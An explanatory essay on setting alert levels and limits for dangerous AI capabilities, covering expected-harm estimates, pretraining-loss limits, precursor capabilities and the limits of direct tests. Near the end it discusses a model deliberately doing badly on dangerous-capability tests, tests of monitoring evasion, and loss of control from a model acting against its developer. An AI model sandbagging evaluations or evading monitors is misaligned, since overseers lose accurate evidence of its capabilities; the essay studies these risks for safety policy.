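Suppose criminals attempt a type of attack 1,000 times a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $2 million. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If AI raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 2%, the expected harm rises to $60 million, so AI adds $40 million. If the developer releases the model only to vetted customers and this cuts exposure by three quarters, AI adds $10 million instead. An alert level based on expected harm would therefore depend on the developer's release plans as well as the model's abilities.

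The calculation needs better data than anyone has. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of $500 billion a year for worldwide cybercrime damage, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If regulators wanted to act when AI added $1 billion a year, that would be a 1% increase at the bottom of the range and a 0.1% increase at the top. The researchers describe their cyber figures as illustrative and conclude that the evidence on biology is too thin to support any number.

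One proposed threshold for automated AI research is based on the pace of progress. An auditor would choose a measure of progress, establish a baseline trend and check whether a new model breaks that trend. The auditor would not have to estimate harm, but it can take months to distinguish a real change of pace from noise. A pace threshold would work better as an early warning if companies also had to act when an acceleration was plausible but unproven.

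### Limits based on pretraining loss

OpenAI's Pachocki has proposed using a slow indicator as a limit as well as a warning. Companies would agree not to pass certain levels, based on pretraining loss "and other measurements", until they had met specific safety requirements for how well people can understand and monitor AI behaviour (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development*, 2026).

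Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development*, points out that Pachocki does not name a level or a safety milestone, and that it is unclear who would check compliance. Pachocki does say he expects more transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news. He does not say which capabilities.

Loss falls as models improve, so the alert level is above the threshold. To give nine months of warning before loss reaches 0.70, the alert level would need to be about 0.717 at the old pace of 0.022 a year, or about 0.817 at the pace Cotra and Denain estimated for the period since February 2026. OpenAI has already trained a model with a loss of about 0.76. At the new pace, loss would fall from there to 0.70 in less than five months, too little time for six months of preparation.

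The AI Futures Project's main worry about the plan is an overhang, a stock of improvements that companies have discovered but not used. Researchers can keep finding better training methods while a limit holds, so the next model could improve suddenly if the limit ends or a company breaks it. For example, if methods improve threefold a year, a company could get about 1.7 times as much from the same compute as soon as a six-month limit ended. An alert level based on the usual trend would not allow for that jump.

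Larsen and colleagues also think companies might reach a superhuman AI researcher by improving only the later stages of training. Auditors would have to check for manipulation, and it may not be clear what counts as manipulation if a company changes how it splits text into tokens or trains for something other than predicting the next token. They still favour the limit, because delay would give more time and the first version would be a baseline to improve on. They would like it more if it also restricted research on pretraining methods. Comparing companies seems solvable to them, since a third party could test every company's models on the same data.

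Anthropic's Kaplan objects that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, because loss is only a lower bound on capability. According to Faisal, Kaplan also warns that companies might respond by training smaller base models and relying more on later training, which could be less safe. Lorica reports that Anthropic is also concerned that companies could spend the time finding better ways to train models.

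Kaplan would instead combine a capability score with the tests of monitoring evasion and research speedup. Kaplan would also have auditors inside the companies check the results, including those for unreleased models. This covers more of what could go wrong, but the pace of AI research is hard to measure, and developers can train models to do well on the benchmarks behind a capability score.

Kaplan's objection weakens the case for using loss as a limit more than the case for using it as an alert. If a low loss usually means a capable model, it is a good reason to test that model thoroughly, though a high loss doesn't justify skipping the tests. Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning starts, which gives them some extra notice. Mowshowitz argues that companies should publish their loss figures even if outsiders can't compare them between companies, because the changes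 from one of a company's models to the next are informative.

### Do milder capabilities appear first?

All these alerts assume that something measurable will change before the dangerous capability arrives. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) use the term "precursor capabilities" for the milder abilities that developers look for. They point out that a precursor helps only if it exists, evaluators can measure it, and it appears early enough. The gap between a precursor and the dangerous capability may be shorter than the time between tests. The two may also appear together, for instance because one new training method produces both.

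There is reason to expect precursors for long operations. If a task has 20 equally difficult steps and errors become steadily rarer, models will complete five-step versions first. If the error rate halves every year, as in an earlier example, models reach about 60% success on the five-step task two years earlier than they do on the 20-step one.

This warning fails if one difficult step is holding the model back. Tests of the easier steps could keep triggering warnings for years, and then an improvement on the hard step could make the whole operation possible without further warning. To prevent this, evaluators should test the hardest steps separately and treat a sudden improvement on any of them as a warning.

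The record so far is moderately encouraging. Precursors of some kind appeared before Anthropic's and OpenAI's announcements about biology and OpenAI's about cybersecurity, but the companies' own warnings came only two to five months ahead.

If AI's success on the written virology test was a precursor of practical help for novices, it came early, but nobody knows how early. A precursor with an unknown lead time can justify preparation, but developers can't use it to work out when they must finish preparing.

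Evaluators can also miss a precursor that already exists. Barnett and Thiergart cite a security test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of instances of a common type of software flaw. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Better software alone would have moved the model from well below a 30% alert threshold to well above it. Evaluators therefore need to repeat important tests when tools improve as well as when new models arrive.

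### Using indicators to schedule direct tests

Slow indicators such as compute or loss are easy to track and available early, but they provide little evidence about any particular danger. Testing for the danger directly provides better evidence but can be slow and expensive. It therefore makes sense to use the indicators to decide when to test and which models to test first, and to base decisions about safeguards on the direct tests.

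The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes two kinds of assessment that fit this arrangement. The first compares a new model with an older one that the developer has judged safe enough to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, for example, it probably poses no greater biological risk. The second kind tests for the specific capabilities whose absence is limiting a threat. A developer could use the first to screen every model and the second whenever a model does better than the older one or passes an alert level.

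The alert level must also leave time for the direct test. If a trial with human participants takes two months, the total delay in the worked example grows from nine months to 11, and the alert level falls from about a sixth of the threshold to an eighth. Developers can save some of this time by designing the trial and recruiting participants before the alert.

Direct tests are better at showing that a model has a capability than at showing that it lacks one. If a model fails 30 independent attempts at an attack, its true success rate could still be as high as 9.5% at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The failures are less reassuring if the attempts were not independent or the evaluators did not find the best way to use the model. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that current evaluations cannot establish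 an upper limit on what a model can do.

Tests are also becoming too easy to show that a model is below a threshold. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) notes that by early 2026, leading models could reliably do all but about a dozen tasks in METR's suite. A policy therefore needs a rule for inconclusive tests. If an indicator is past the alert level and direct tests can't rule out the capability, it is safer to apply the stronger protections, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

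A model might also deliberately do badly on a test of a dangerous capability. Its result would then look inconsistent with its low loss or high scores on ordinary tasks. The same mismatch could appear if the developer had removed hazardous material from the training data, so evaluators should find the cause before they rely on the result.

Testing before release is early enough to prevent most misuse by customers, because the developer can still withhold the model. But it may be too late to prevent harm from a model that acts against its developer's wishes. Barnett and Thiergart warn that training such a model and using it inside the company could already lead to a loss of control. For that risk, developers would need to check the indicators during training and run the direct tests before giving the model access to the company's systems.
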